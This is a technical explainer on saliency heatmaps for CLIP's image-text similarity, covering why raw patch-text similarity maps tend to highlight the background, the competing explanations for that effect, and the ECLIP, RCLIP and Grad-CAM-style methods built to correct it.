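# Saliency maps for CLIP image-text similarity and the background-highlighting problem

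## CLIP's similarity score and the heatmaps made from it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single score for how well they match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a way to learn about images from ordinary captions instead of a fixed list of category labels. It has since become a common component of image search, segmentation and image generation. The score doesn't show where in the image the match lies. A saliency map, or heatmap, is meant to show this by assigning a value to every region of the image, with high values marking the regions that produced the score. The simplest CLIP heatmaps often show background highlighting, meaning higher values outside the named object than on it.

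### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two separate networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, the image embedding $F_I$. The text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector of the same length, the text embedding $F_T$. No information passes between the two networks on the way. The score is the cosine of the angle between their outputs:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

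Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes all $N\times N$ cosines. Training raises the $N$ cosines of the true pairs and lowers the other $N^2-N$. For image $i$ the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(I_i,T_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(I_i,T_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. A mirror-image term does the same for each text, and the two are averaged. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every image had to pick out its own caption from among 32,767 wrong ones.

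The team first tried to train the model to predict the exact words of each caption, but abandoned this because it learned too slowly. Training it to predict only which whole text belongs to which image was several times more efficient. The drawback for heatmaps is that nothing in the training data ties the word "surfboard" to a particular patch of pixels. Any feature of the photograph that helps to identify the right caption lowers the loss, including the sea as well as the board.

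In zero-shot classification, a user writes one sentence per category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the category whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Several of the tests below depend on the accuracy of this method.

### Inside the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues released CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, and most work on heatmaps concerns the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this network, which treats an image as a sequence of small squares called patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image has a 14 by 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, 196 in total, or a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches. A heatmap read from the patches can be no finer than the patch grid, even if it looks smooth when enlarged.

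A linear map turns each square into a vector, called a patch token, and a code for the square's position is added to it. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts from learned values rather than pixels. The sequence then passes through several layers (twelve in the "Base" size), each with an attention step and a feed-forward step.

In the attention step, three linear projections give every token a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The new information for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

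$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine how much of token $j$'s value goes into the output for token $i$. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own projections. The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

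Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. The final class token is therefore a running total. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write the image embedding as

$$F_I=P z^{0}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,a^{l}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,m^{l}_{\text{cls}}$$

where $z^0_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token at the start, $a^l_{\text{cls}}$ and $m^l_{\text{cls}}$ are what the attention and feed-forward steps of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is a final linear projection into the space that images and texts share. (The formula leaves out a normalization step.) Since each attention term is itself a sum over tokens, one can divide it further, patch by patch. The division covers direct contributions only. By the later layers a token that sits over a patch of grass has already absorbed material from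 the rest of the picture, and a sum of this kind credits all of it to the grass.

### The unused outputs

Only the final state of the class token enters the score. In the last layer, the class token's query meets the keys of all the tokens and collects their values; then come the feed-forward step, the normalization and the projection $P$. The same layer also computes new states for the patch tokens, but no later step reads them. One could replace every final patch token with random numbers and the score would not move. In symbols, for every patch $i$,

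$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i^{L}}=0$$

In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues tried to trace the score backward through a vision transformer. The gradients in the last layer were zero everywhere except at the class token, so they used the layer before it.

Training follows the same gradient, so it never corrected the final patch tokens directly. They are still not arbitrary, because patch tokens in earlier layers feed the class token and the last layer applies the same weights to every token. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue from this symmetry in *DenseCLIP* that the patch outputs might behave much like the class output and also align with text. The symmetry is incomplete, however, because training shaped the last layer's query projection only through the class token's query. The loss never directly constrained how patches attend to one another in that layer. *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023),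 a segmentation paper, makes the general point that CLIP produces good features for whole images but was not trained to produce good feature maps.

CLIP's other image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. It produces a grid of features, 7 by 7 for the ResNet-50 version at the usual input size, and each cell of the grid holds one value for each of many channels. A channel responds to some learned visual pattern. An ordinary ResNet would average the grid. CLIP's version ends instead in attention pooling, which Rao and colleagues describe in this way: average the grid into one vector $\bar{x}$, put it in front of the grid features $x$, and run a single attention layer,

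$$[\bar{z},\,z]=\operatorname{Attention}([\bar{x},\,x])$$

The output $\bar{z}$ becomes the image embedding, and the outputs $z$ at the grid positions go unused, like the final patch tokens in a vision transformer. The grid $x$ that enters the pooling, however, affects the score and receives a gradient. A method that works backward from the score can therefore use the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, but in a vision transformer it must go back one layer from the last.

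### Class activation maps

The standard heatmap for image classifiers before CLIP was the class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised it for convolutional networks that end in two simple operations: a pooling step that sums (or, up to a constant, averages) each channel over the grid, and a linear classifier. Write $f_{kp}$ for the value of channel $k$ at grid position $p$ and $w_{ck}$ for the weight that the classifier gives channel $k$ in class $c$. Ignoring a constant term, the class score is

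$$\text{score}_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\sum_p f_{kp}\Big)=\sum_p H_{cp},\qquad H_{cp}=\sum_k w_{ck}\,f_{kp}$$

The second expression only changes the order of the sums in the first. The heatmap $H_c$ is a weighted sum of feature channels, and its values add up exactly to the score it explains. The maps located objects well. A network trained without bounding boxes reached a top-5 localization error of 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for AlexNet, an older network trained with them. The maps tended to highlight a distinctive part of an object, such as the head of a hen.

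Chen and colleagues note that this method does not carry over to CLIP's ResNets, which lack both the plain average and the classification layer. The missing classification layer is the smaller problem, because a text embedding can serve as a row of classifier weights for the final image embedding. But CLIP computes that image embedding from the grid by attention pooling, whose weights vary with the image, the position and the head, so no fixed weight links channel $k$ to the word "hen" across the whole grid. Later methods still use a weighted sum of channels, but get the weights from gradients or from trial runs on altered images.

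### Three ways to make a heatmap

The most direct approach reads the patches forward. It sends each final patch token through the projection $P$ and takes its cosine with the text embedding, which gives the similarity map:

$$M_i=\cos\big(P z_i^{L},\,F_T\big)$$

One then usually rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The heatmap needs only one pass through the network. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still starts segmentation from the cosine similarity between patch embeddings and class-name embeddings. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP*, the heatmap is a weak explanation of the score because the features it highlights need not be ones the prediction used.

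Other methods work backward from the score. Some take the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if an internal feature changed slightly. Others divide the score among the features of one layer, then the layer before, and so on. A feature with no influence on the score gets no gradient, so the unused outputs get no weight. But a gradient describes small changes, so it may not predict well how the score would change if a whole region were removed.

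Masking tests that question by experiment. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover an image with thousands of random masks, run the model on each result and average the masks, weighted by the score that each one left standing:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{s_1 M_1(\lambda)+s_2 M_2(\lambda)+\dots+s_n M_n(\lambda)}{n\,p}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ leaves that pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, $s_i$ is the model's score for the image under mask $i$, $n$ is the number of masks, and $p$ is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. In practice the masks have soft edges, because Petsiuk and colleagues worried that switching single pixels on and off could make the score jump erratically. The method needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. Zhao and colleagues timed it at 6.2 seconds per image on a graphics card that produced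 a gradient-based map in about 0.01 seconds. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the type and resolution of the masks.

### Measuring a heatmap against the object

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a mask or box that a person drew around the object. The commonest measure is intersection over union. If $R$ is the region where the heatmap exceeds some threshold and $G$ is the object's mask, then

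$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap G|}{|R\cup G|}$$

and mIoU is the mean over many cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, compute it separately for each label that is present in an image. Chen and colleagues use a variant with boxes, which counts a success when the box around the largest bright region overlaps the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

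The pointing game looks at the brightest point alone. If it falls on the object, that is a hit:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

A map can score a hit in the pointing game if its highest-valued pixel is inside the mask, even if the rest of the map is noise, so Zhao and colleagues add an "energy" version, which measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the mask.

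Neither measure says outright whether a map is upside down. Li and colleagues introduced mean score contrast (mSC) for this purpose. For each image and label it takes the average heatmap value on the object minus the average off it, then averages over the images of each class and finally over classes:

$$\mathrm{mSC}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{classes}}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{images}}\left(\overline{M}_{\text{on}}-\overline{M}_{\text{off}}\right)$$

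The result lies between −100 and 100 percent, and a negative value means background highlighting. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a photograph has only four patches, two of them on a dog, and that the text is "dog":

| Patch | Cosine with "dog" | Rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Dog's body | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Grass | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sky | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The average is (0.25 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.125 on the dog and (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75 off it. The contrast for this image is 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625, or −62.5 percent. The image counts as a miss in the pointing game because the brightest patch is grass.

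Before rescaling, the cosines average 0.19 for the dog and 0.24 for the background, a gap of only 0.05. If the gaps between all four cosines were ten times smaller, the rescaled values and the −62.5 percent would be the same. The measure reliably shows whether the dog or the background has the higher similarity, but a large value does not imply a large difference.

### Measuring a heatmap against the model

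Deletion and insertion tests dispense with the human mask. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both. Deletion removes pixels from the image in the heatmap's order, brightest first, and records how the model's performance falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. In the form that Zhao and colleagues use for CLIP,

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{del}},\qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}_{\text{ins}}$$

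where $\mathrm{Acc}^{(n)}$ is the accuracy of zero-shot classification after step $n$. Low deletion and high insertion are good, and the difference between them, insertion minus deletion, serves as a summary. With $K=100$ steps of 0.5 percent of the pixels each, their tests stop halfway through the image.

These scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. A classifier may mistake an oval region restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image instead. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from any natural image. It also found that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and more diffuse ones on insertion,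 so a method's rank can change with the test.

Deletion and insertion are meant to measure whether a heatmap is faithful, meaning that it marks what the model used, whether or not a person would have used it. Faithfulness is different from localization. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognizes a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that marks the road would be faithful, but a localization test would penalize it.

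Measurements on CLIP also show that a method can do better on one of these two properties and worse on the other. When Zhao and colleagues compared methods on ImageNet photographs, CLIP Surgery, which alters CLIP's attention to get cleaner maps, had the best overlap with the object's mask (0.347) and a deletion score of 0.312, where lower is better. MaskCLIP, a variant of the similarity map, had a much poorer overlap (0.248) but a better deletion score (0.285). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the evenness of CLIP Surgery's maps, in which the whole object is almost equally bright, so the first pixels deleted are not necessarily the ones CLIP needed most.

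## The raw patch-text similarity map and why it highlights the background

The similarity map compares the text with the final patch tokens, which the score itself leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, used it to examine CLIP's predictions. They enlarged the grid of cosines to the size of the photograph and rescaled it to get the final map $M$, using

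$$\operatorname{norm}(x)=\frac{x-\min(x)}{\max(x)-\min(x)}$$

so that the lowest value in each map becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For a ResNet, the outputs of attention pooling at the grid positions take the place of the patch tokens.

The researchers were surprised to find that the patches around an object usually had a higher cosine similarity with the object's name than the patches on it. This happened with both vision transformers and ResNets. A few of their example maps mark the object correctly, but on average the maps score the background higher than the object.

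### The size of the effect

In the later CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues measured raw CLIP with five image encoders on four datasets. ImageNet-S50 has one labelled category per photograph, PASCAL VOC has 20 object categories and COCO has 80. PASCAL Context also labels surroundings such as sky and grass. The table gives mSC in percent, with mIoU in brackets.

| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | PASCAL VOC | PASCAL Context | COCO |
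|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.5 (28.2) | −27.9 (17.8) | −14.0 (17.0) | −19.2 (10.5) |
| ResNet-101 | −23.3 (28.2) | −23.5 (18.1) | −9.9 (17.5) | −17.3 (10.7) |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.9 (28.1) | −24.1 (17.6) | −17.7 (16.4) | −21.0 (10.2) |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.8 (27.9) | −19.9 (17.4) | −16.7 (15.8) | −23.4 (9.7) |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.3 (27.9) | −24.4 (17.2) | −20.3 (15.6) | −27.5 (9.6) |

All twenty contrasts are negative. A larger network or a finer patch grid doesn't remove the effect, and the wording of the text seems to matter little. The 2022 experiments put a single phrase, "a photo of the", before the category name, while the later ones averaged the text embeddings of 85 phrasings. For ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC, the contrast was −18.6 percent with the single phrase and −19.9 percent with the averaged embeddings.

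PASCAL Context helps test whether the map marks the surroundings whatever the text. If it did, "sky" and "grass" would get positive contrasts and raise the average. The ResNet averages are closer to zero on this dataset, but the average is still negative for every network. The published averages combine objects and surroundings, so they can't show the result for "sky" alone.

The mIoU figures are odd in a different way, because they hardly change from one network to another. On PASCAL VOC all five lie between 17.2 and 18.1 percent. The likely reason is the way Li and colleagues chose the threshold that turns a heatmap into a region. In 2022 they searched in steps of 0.01, separately for each image, for the threshold that best matched the true mask. At the lowest threshold the region $R$ is practically the whole image, and then

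$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|G|}{|\text{image}|}$$

which is just the object's share of the picture. When a map is upside down, raising the threshold removes the object before it removes the background, so the search can do no better than keep everything. A raw mIoU of about 18 percent on PASCAL VOC and 10 percent on COCO is therefore probably close to the average share of the image that a labelled object covers. A mask covering the whole image, made without looking at it, would score about the same. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues don't list average object sizes, but it would explain why five different networks land within about one point of each other on three of the four datasets. It also means that a method with an mIoU slightly above raw CLIP's has barely improved on no localization at all.

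### How rescaling makes small differences look large

Because of the rescaling, nearly equal cosines can produce a vivid heatmap, and a single extreme patch can change how all the others look. Suppose the text is "boat" and the photograph has four patches. Changing only the sky patch's cosine can change how the other three look.

| Patch | Cosine, case A | Rescaled | Cosine, case B | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
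| Hull | 0.2010 | 0.00 | 0.2010 | 0.00 |
| Sail | 0.2014 | 0.20 | 0.2014 | 0.02 |
| Water | 0.2026 | 0.80 | 0.2026 | 0.08 |
| Sky | 0.2030 | 1.00 | 0.2210 | 1.00 |

In case A, the highest and lowest cosines differ by only 0.002, about one percent of their value, yet the contrast is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, or −80 percent.

In case B the boat and the water have the same cosines as before, but they look almost equally dark in the heatmap because one extreme patch now sets the top of the scale. The contrast shrinks to −53 percent even though the gap in cosine between the background and the boat has grown. One therefore can't compare brightness between similarity maps or use it to judge the strength of a match. Even the name of something absent from the photograph produces a map that runs from 0 to 1.

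Rescaling keeps the order of the patches, however, so it can exaggerate background highlighting but can't cause it.

### The pooling explanation

In 2022, Li and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing parts of CLIP and redrawing the map. They started with the image encoder, because the attention in CLIP's last layer is scattered and follows objects poorly. They replaced that encoder with one initialized from the weights of DINO, a vision transformer that was trained on images without labels or captions and whose attention follows objects well. The attention became cleaner, but the similarity map still highlighted the background. Li and colleagues show this result with example images and don't report an mSC for it.

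They then turned to pooling. They froze CLIP's encoders and trained a new pair of linear projections, one for images and one for texts, on Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned pictures. Only the pooling differed between runs:

| Pooling | mSC (%) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, a weighted average | −13.9 | 17.9 |
| Plain average | −4.1 | 19.1 |
| Maximum | 16.7 | 35.5 |

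Max pooling takes the largest value of each channel across all patches. It was the only one of the three that made the map highlight the foreground instead of the background.

Li and colleagues call their explanation semantic shift. For each of the 512 channels, they found the patch whose value is closest to the pooled value and treated it as the source of the channel's information. These source patches cluster with max pooling, but with attention pooling they spread out, and many cross the object's outline. On PASCAL VOC with ViT-B/16, an average of 115 channels moved from the object to the background and 79 moved the other way, together about 38 percent of the channels. Li and colleagues argue that the text then matches background positions instead of the object.

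The pooling experiment is better evidence than the channel count. A maximum comes from one patch, but an average comes from all of them, so the patch whose value is closest to the average has no special role in producing it. The direction of the shift is also inconsistent. For objects that cover a quarter of the image or less, more channels moved toward the object (78) than away from it (45). But the map also highlights the background on COCO, where labelled objects seem to cover about a tenth of the image on average.

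A simple model shows how averaging could still favour the background. Suppose every background patch points in direction $b$ and every object patch in direction $o$, at right angles to $b$, and let $\beta$ be the background's share of the image. The pooled vector is $\beta b+(1-\beta)o$, and its cosines with the two kinds of patch are

$$\cos(\text{pooled},b)=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(1-\beta)^2}},\qquad \cos(\text{pooled},o)=\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(1-\beta)^2}}$$

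Suppose background patches make up a fraction $\beta=0.8$ of the image, and the background and object features are orthogonal unit vectors. The average-pooled vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the background and 0.24 with the object. Training pulls the caption's embedding toward this vector, which is mostly background. Max pooling doesn't weight features by area, so even a small object can supply the largest value in a channel.

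But dogs appear in photographs with many different backgrounds, so over millions of captions the word "dog" should end up close to the dog, which is what those photographs have in common. Averaging alone is also not enough to make a map highlight the background instead of the object. The ordinary image classifiers in Zhou and colleagues' work on class activation maps also ended in average pooling, and their maps located objects well. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not explain why pooling matters more in CLIP than in a network trained on images alone.

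### ECLIP and RCLIP

Li and colleagues built two corrections on this diagnosis. ECLIP (Explainable CLIP) keeps max pooling and adds a mask during training. The mask $A_i$ is the attention that DINO's last layer gives to patch $i$, averaged over its heads, and the pooled value of channel $c$ is

$$F_{\text{pooled},c}=\max_i\big(A_i\,F_{i,c}\big)$$

where $F_{i,c}$ is the value of channel $c$ at patch $i$. The mask weakens patches that DINO's attention passes over, so the maximum tends to come from the main object. The contrastive loss then trains the two new projections, with everything else in CLIP frozen. To draw a heatmap, ECLIP drops the mask and takes the cosine between each patch and the text through the new projections.

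Averaged over three datasets, ECLIP raised mSC for ViT-B/32 from −23.5 to 31.9 percent and mIoU from 18.5 to 45.5 percent. Much of the gain comes from the mask, which raised mIoU from 35.5 to 45.5 percent when added to max pooling in the pooling experiment.

Classification still uses CLIP's original projections, so its accuracy doesn't change. A CLIP trained from scratch on the same three million pictures was far worse at recognition, with a mean average precision of 46.8 percent on PASCAL VOC, compared with 80.3 percent for the original. However, ECLIP's heatmap depends on projections that CLIP's score doesn't use, and on a mask from another network. Li and colleagues themselves say in the CLIP Surgery paper that methods with extra fine-tuning of this kind don't explain the original model.

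RCLIP (Reversed CLIP) needs no training at all. It turns the similarity map upside down:

$$M_r=|1-M|$$

The absolute value changes nothing, since $M$ already lies between 0 and 1. With ViT-B/16 over three datasets, RCLIP's mean mSC was 19.1 percent, compared with −19.1 for the raw map. This looks like a success but follows from algebra, because

$$(1-\overline M_{\text{on}})-(1-\overline M_{\text{off}})=-(\overline M_{\text{on}}-\overline M_{\text{off}})$$

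where $\overline M_{\text{on}}$ and $\overline M_{\text{off}}$ are the average values on and off the object. Any map with a negative contrast gets a positive one of the same size.

Reversing the raw map raised the mIoU from 18.4 to 36.1 percent, above the 29.5 percent of GAME, a method that traces gradients through CLIP's attention layers. On COCO, the reversed map (RCLIP) scored 24.8 percent and ECLIP 23.4 percent. The patches with the lowest similarity must therefore overlap the object quite well. Reversing random noise would not have produced this gain, so the raw map contains information about where the object is, but with the sign reversed.

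RCLIP's success doesn't show that the map responds to the text. In a photograph with one main object, a map that is dark wherever something stands out would do well after inversion, whatever the text. CLIP's maps may be like this, because Li and colleagues later found that the similarity map for an empty text looks much like the maps for real labels. Inversion also spoils the minority of maps that already highlighted the object, and a user without a mask of the object can't tell which these are. RCLIP also doesn't show whether CLIP's score depends on the background, which takes masking experiments to test. The final patch tokens don't affect the score, so neither $M$ nor $1-M$ shows which parts of the image produced it.

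### Patch outputs that training never used

The same fact about the final patch tokens suggests a second explanation. CLIP's loss depends only on the class token's final state, so training never required a patch over a dog to resemble the word "dog". *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason CLIP's patch features match text poorly.

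*Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (2022) tests this directly by applying zero-shot classification to every patch, comparing the patch with the text for each category. Accuracy is low in pretrained CLIP for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and it rises significantly after training that aligns patches with text. ECLIP fits this pattern, since its new projections were learned directly from patch features.

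All twenty contrasts in the table above are negative, meaning that the background scores higher than the object each time, and RCLIP works because this error is so regular. A lack of anything tying the patch outputs to local content would explain why a map is poor, but not why it is always wrong in the same direction. If that were the only cause, the object should score slightly higher by chance on some networks or datasets.

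The patches also contain usable local information without further training. In the CLIP Surgery paper, Li and colleagues changed only how tokens attend to one another in the last layer, and mSC on PASCAL Context rose from −16.7 to 29.1 percent.

This result narrows the problem to the last layer. The patch tokens that enter it already match the right words to a useful degree, but the match is damaged inside the layer, where training shaped the computation for the class token alone. Zhao and colleagues skip the last layer's attention step for the same reason when they need patch features for fine-tuning. This still doesn't explain why the damage favours the background, which CLIP Surgery attributes to the attention between tokens.

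### Background patches that store global information

A third explanation does predict the direction. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that many vision transformers reuse a few patch tokens to store information about the whole image. These tokens make up around 2 percent of the patches and have a norm (length) about ten times that of the others. They usually appear in uniform areas, such as plain background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours and losing its content does little harm.

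Darcet and colleagues worked mainly with DINOv2, a successor to DINO. They trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position with 41.7 percent accuracy from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8 percent from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were more useful for recovering information about the whole image. A classifier given one high-norm token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent when given an ordinary token.

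CLIP-like models have such tokens too. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In the Base-size model, ImageNet accuracy was 69.5 percent with high-norm tokens and 59.2 percent with ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens were much worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch.

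This could make the background score higher than the object in a similarity map. A patch of sky that stores a summary of the whole photograph resembles the class token, which in turn resembles the caption. The sky token then has a high cosine similarity with "boat" because it encodes a photograph with a boat in it, while the token for a patch on the hull still encodes a piece of hull.

Such tokens may also affect the patches around them. According to *Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2024), "global" patches in CLIP's later layers draw strong attention from all other tokens, which weakens the link between a token and the content of its patch.

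Darcet and colleagues propose adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and training the network with them. The network then stores its global information in the registers, and the high-norm patches disappear. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same result without training. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the high-norm tokens appear after the feed-forward step of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons in that layer seem to cause them. Jiang and colleagues chose ten such "register neurons" from the early layers, added one extra token to the input, copied each neuron's highest activation to that token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The patches lost their extreme norms, and zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent. When they set the neurons to zero without adding the extra token, accuracy fell by about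 20 percent, so the network needs somewhere to store this information.

They also showed that a patch loses its own content when it becomes a store. CLIP often misclassifies an object when an attacker has written another object's name on it. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5 to 7.5 percent.

The extra token had a mixed effect on heatmaps. The class token's attention map overlapped objects better, with mIoU rising from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, but the success rate for object discovery from OpenCLIP's internal features barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9 percent. Neither test involves text, so the results don't show whether the extra token would make the similarity map highlight objects instead of the background.

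### Tests that separate the explanations

The ResNet results are evidence against stored global information as the general cause of background highlighting. Darcet and colleagues describe patch tokens that a transformer reuses over many layers of attention. A CLIP ResNet has only one attention layer, at the end, yet a ResNet has the most negative contrast in the table, −27.9 percent. The other two explanations apply to both kinds of network, since both pool by a weighted average and leave the outputs at individual positions unused.

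The DINO experiment also suggests that maps can highlight the background without high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found no such tokens in the original DINO, and Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this. Yet when Li and colleagues initialized an encoder with DINO's weights, its maps still highlighted the background. This evidence is weaker because it rests on a few pictures and any further training could have changed the tokens.

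The number of high-norm tokens is also too small to account for the effect directly. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches, and 2 percent of that is about four. Suppose an object covers 18 percent of the image, which leaves about 160 background patches. Let four of these have the top value of 1, and let all the other patches, on and off the object, share one lower value. The contrast can then be no stronger than

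$$-\frac{4}{160}=-2.5\%$$

whereas the measured value on PASCAL VOC is −19.9 percent. CLIP would need about eight times as many such tokens. The figure of 2 percent comes from DINOv2 and may be too low for CLIP, but the gap is wide. If global information is behind background highlighting in vision transformers, it must have spread through attention to ordinary background patches as well.

The average pooling results are harder to explain if the only problem is that patch outputs are untrained. The loss reached every patch through the new projections, and mSC rose from −13.9 to −4.1 percent but stayed negative. Training that involves the patches evidently helps, but the result also depends on whether the loss rewards individual patches or only their sum. Max pooling rewarded individual patches and produced a positive contrast.

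The method of Jiang and colleagues would allow a cleaner experiment on vision transformers. One could use it to move the high-norm tokens out of the image, leave the rest of CLIP unchanged, and recompute the similarity map and its mSC. If stored global information causes the inversion, the mSC should rise to zero or above. If pooling or the untrained last layer causes it, the mSC should stay close to −20 percent.

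## Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM applied to CLIP

The similarity map relies on outputs that don't affect CLIP's score. Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM instead use an earlier layer whose features do affect it. Each method computes its map as a weighted sum of that layer's feature channels, as in a class activation map. Grad-CAM gets the weights from gradients, while ScoreCAM gets them by running CLIP on masked images. gScoreCAM also runs CLIP on masked images, but uses gradients to choose which ones to run.

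### Grad-CAM with a cosine score

*Grad-CAM* (2016), short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, extended class activation maps to networks that don't end in a plain average and a linear classifier. Let $A^k_p$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $p$ on a grid of $n$ positions, and let $y$ be the output to explain. The weight of a channel is its average gradient over the grid. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

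$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_p},\qquad L_p=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big)$$

In an ordinary classifier, $y$ is the score of one class before the softmax. CLIP has no fixed classes, so $y$ is the cosine $s(I,T)$ instead. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models in surgery, gives this version for ResNet-based models. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

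If a network ends in a plain average over $n$ positions and a linear classifier, the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_k/n$ at every position, where $w_k$ is the classifier's weight for that channel. Grad-CAM then reproduces the class activation map, up to a constant factor and without the negative values. CLIP's ResNets use attention pooling instead, so the gradient varies by position, and Grad-CAM averages this variation away. For example, if raising a channel at the dog increases the "dog" score and raising it at the grass lowers the score equally, the channel's weight is zero. The channel then disappears from the map, although it affected the score in both places.

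Before negative values are removed, $L_p$ is the dot product of the features at position $p$ with a vector $\alpha$ that is the same at every position. This has the same form as a similarity map, but it uses features from an earlier layer and replaces the text embedding with $\alpha$. The gradients only determine $\alpha$, so they don't distinguish one position from another.

### Choosing features in a transformer

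A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted to use other features. These could come from the tokens entering a block, its attention matrix, the outputs of its attention heads or several points in its feed-forward half, and each choice changes what the heatmap means. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted it.

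A common method drops the class token, puts the patch tokens back on their grid and treats each token dimension as a channel. Wall and colleagues stress that this reshaping is only for display. It doesn't show that each dimension in the transformer stores a separate visual pattern, as Grad-CAM assumes each convolutional channel does.

CLIP's final patch tokens have zero gradient, so Chen and colleagues use the output of the second-to-last block, which in ViT-B/32 is a 7 by 7 grid with 768 channels. These tokens still reach the class token through the last attention step. But many rounds of attention have already mixed information between patches, so a high value at one position may reflect content from elsewhere in the image.

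*CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (2022) changes the score as well. A caption can mention several things at once, so CLIP's training doesn't force the categories in a picture to compete. The paper makes them compete by taking the gradient of a softmax over categories. If $Y_c$ is the cosine for category $c$ divided by the temperature, then

$$\pi_c=\frac{e^{Y_c}}{\sum_{j}e^{Y_j}},\qquad \alpha_k^{\text{softmax}}=\pi_c\Big(\alpha_k^{(c)}-\sum_j \pi_j\,\alpha_k^{(j)}\Big)$$

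where $\alpha_k^{(j)}$ is the ordinary Grad-CAM weight for $Y_j$. The second formula follows from the chain rule. A channel that raises every category equally gets a weight of zero.

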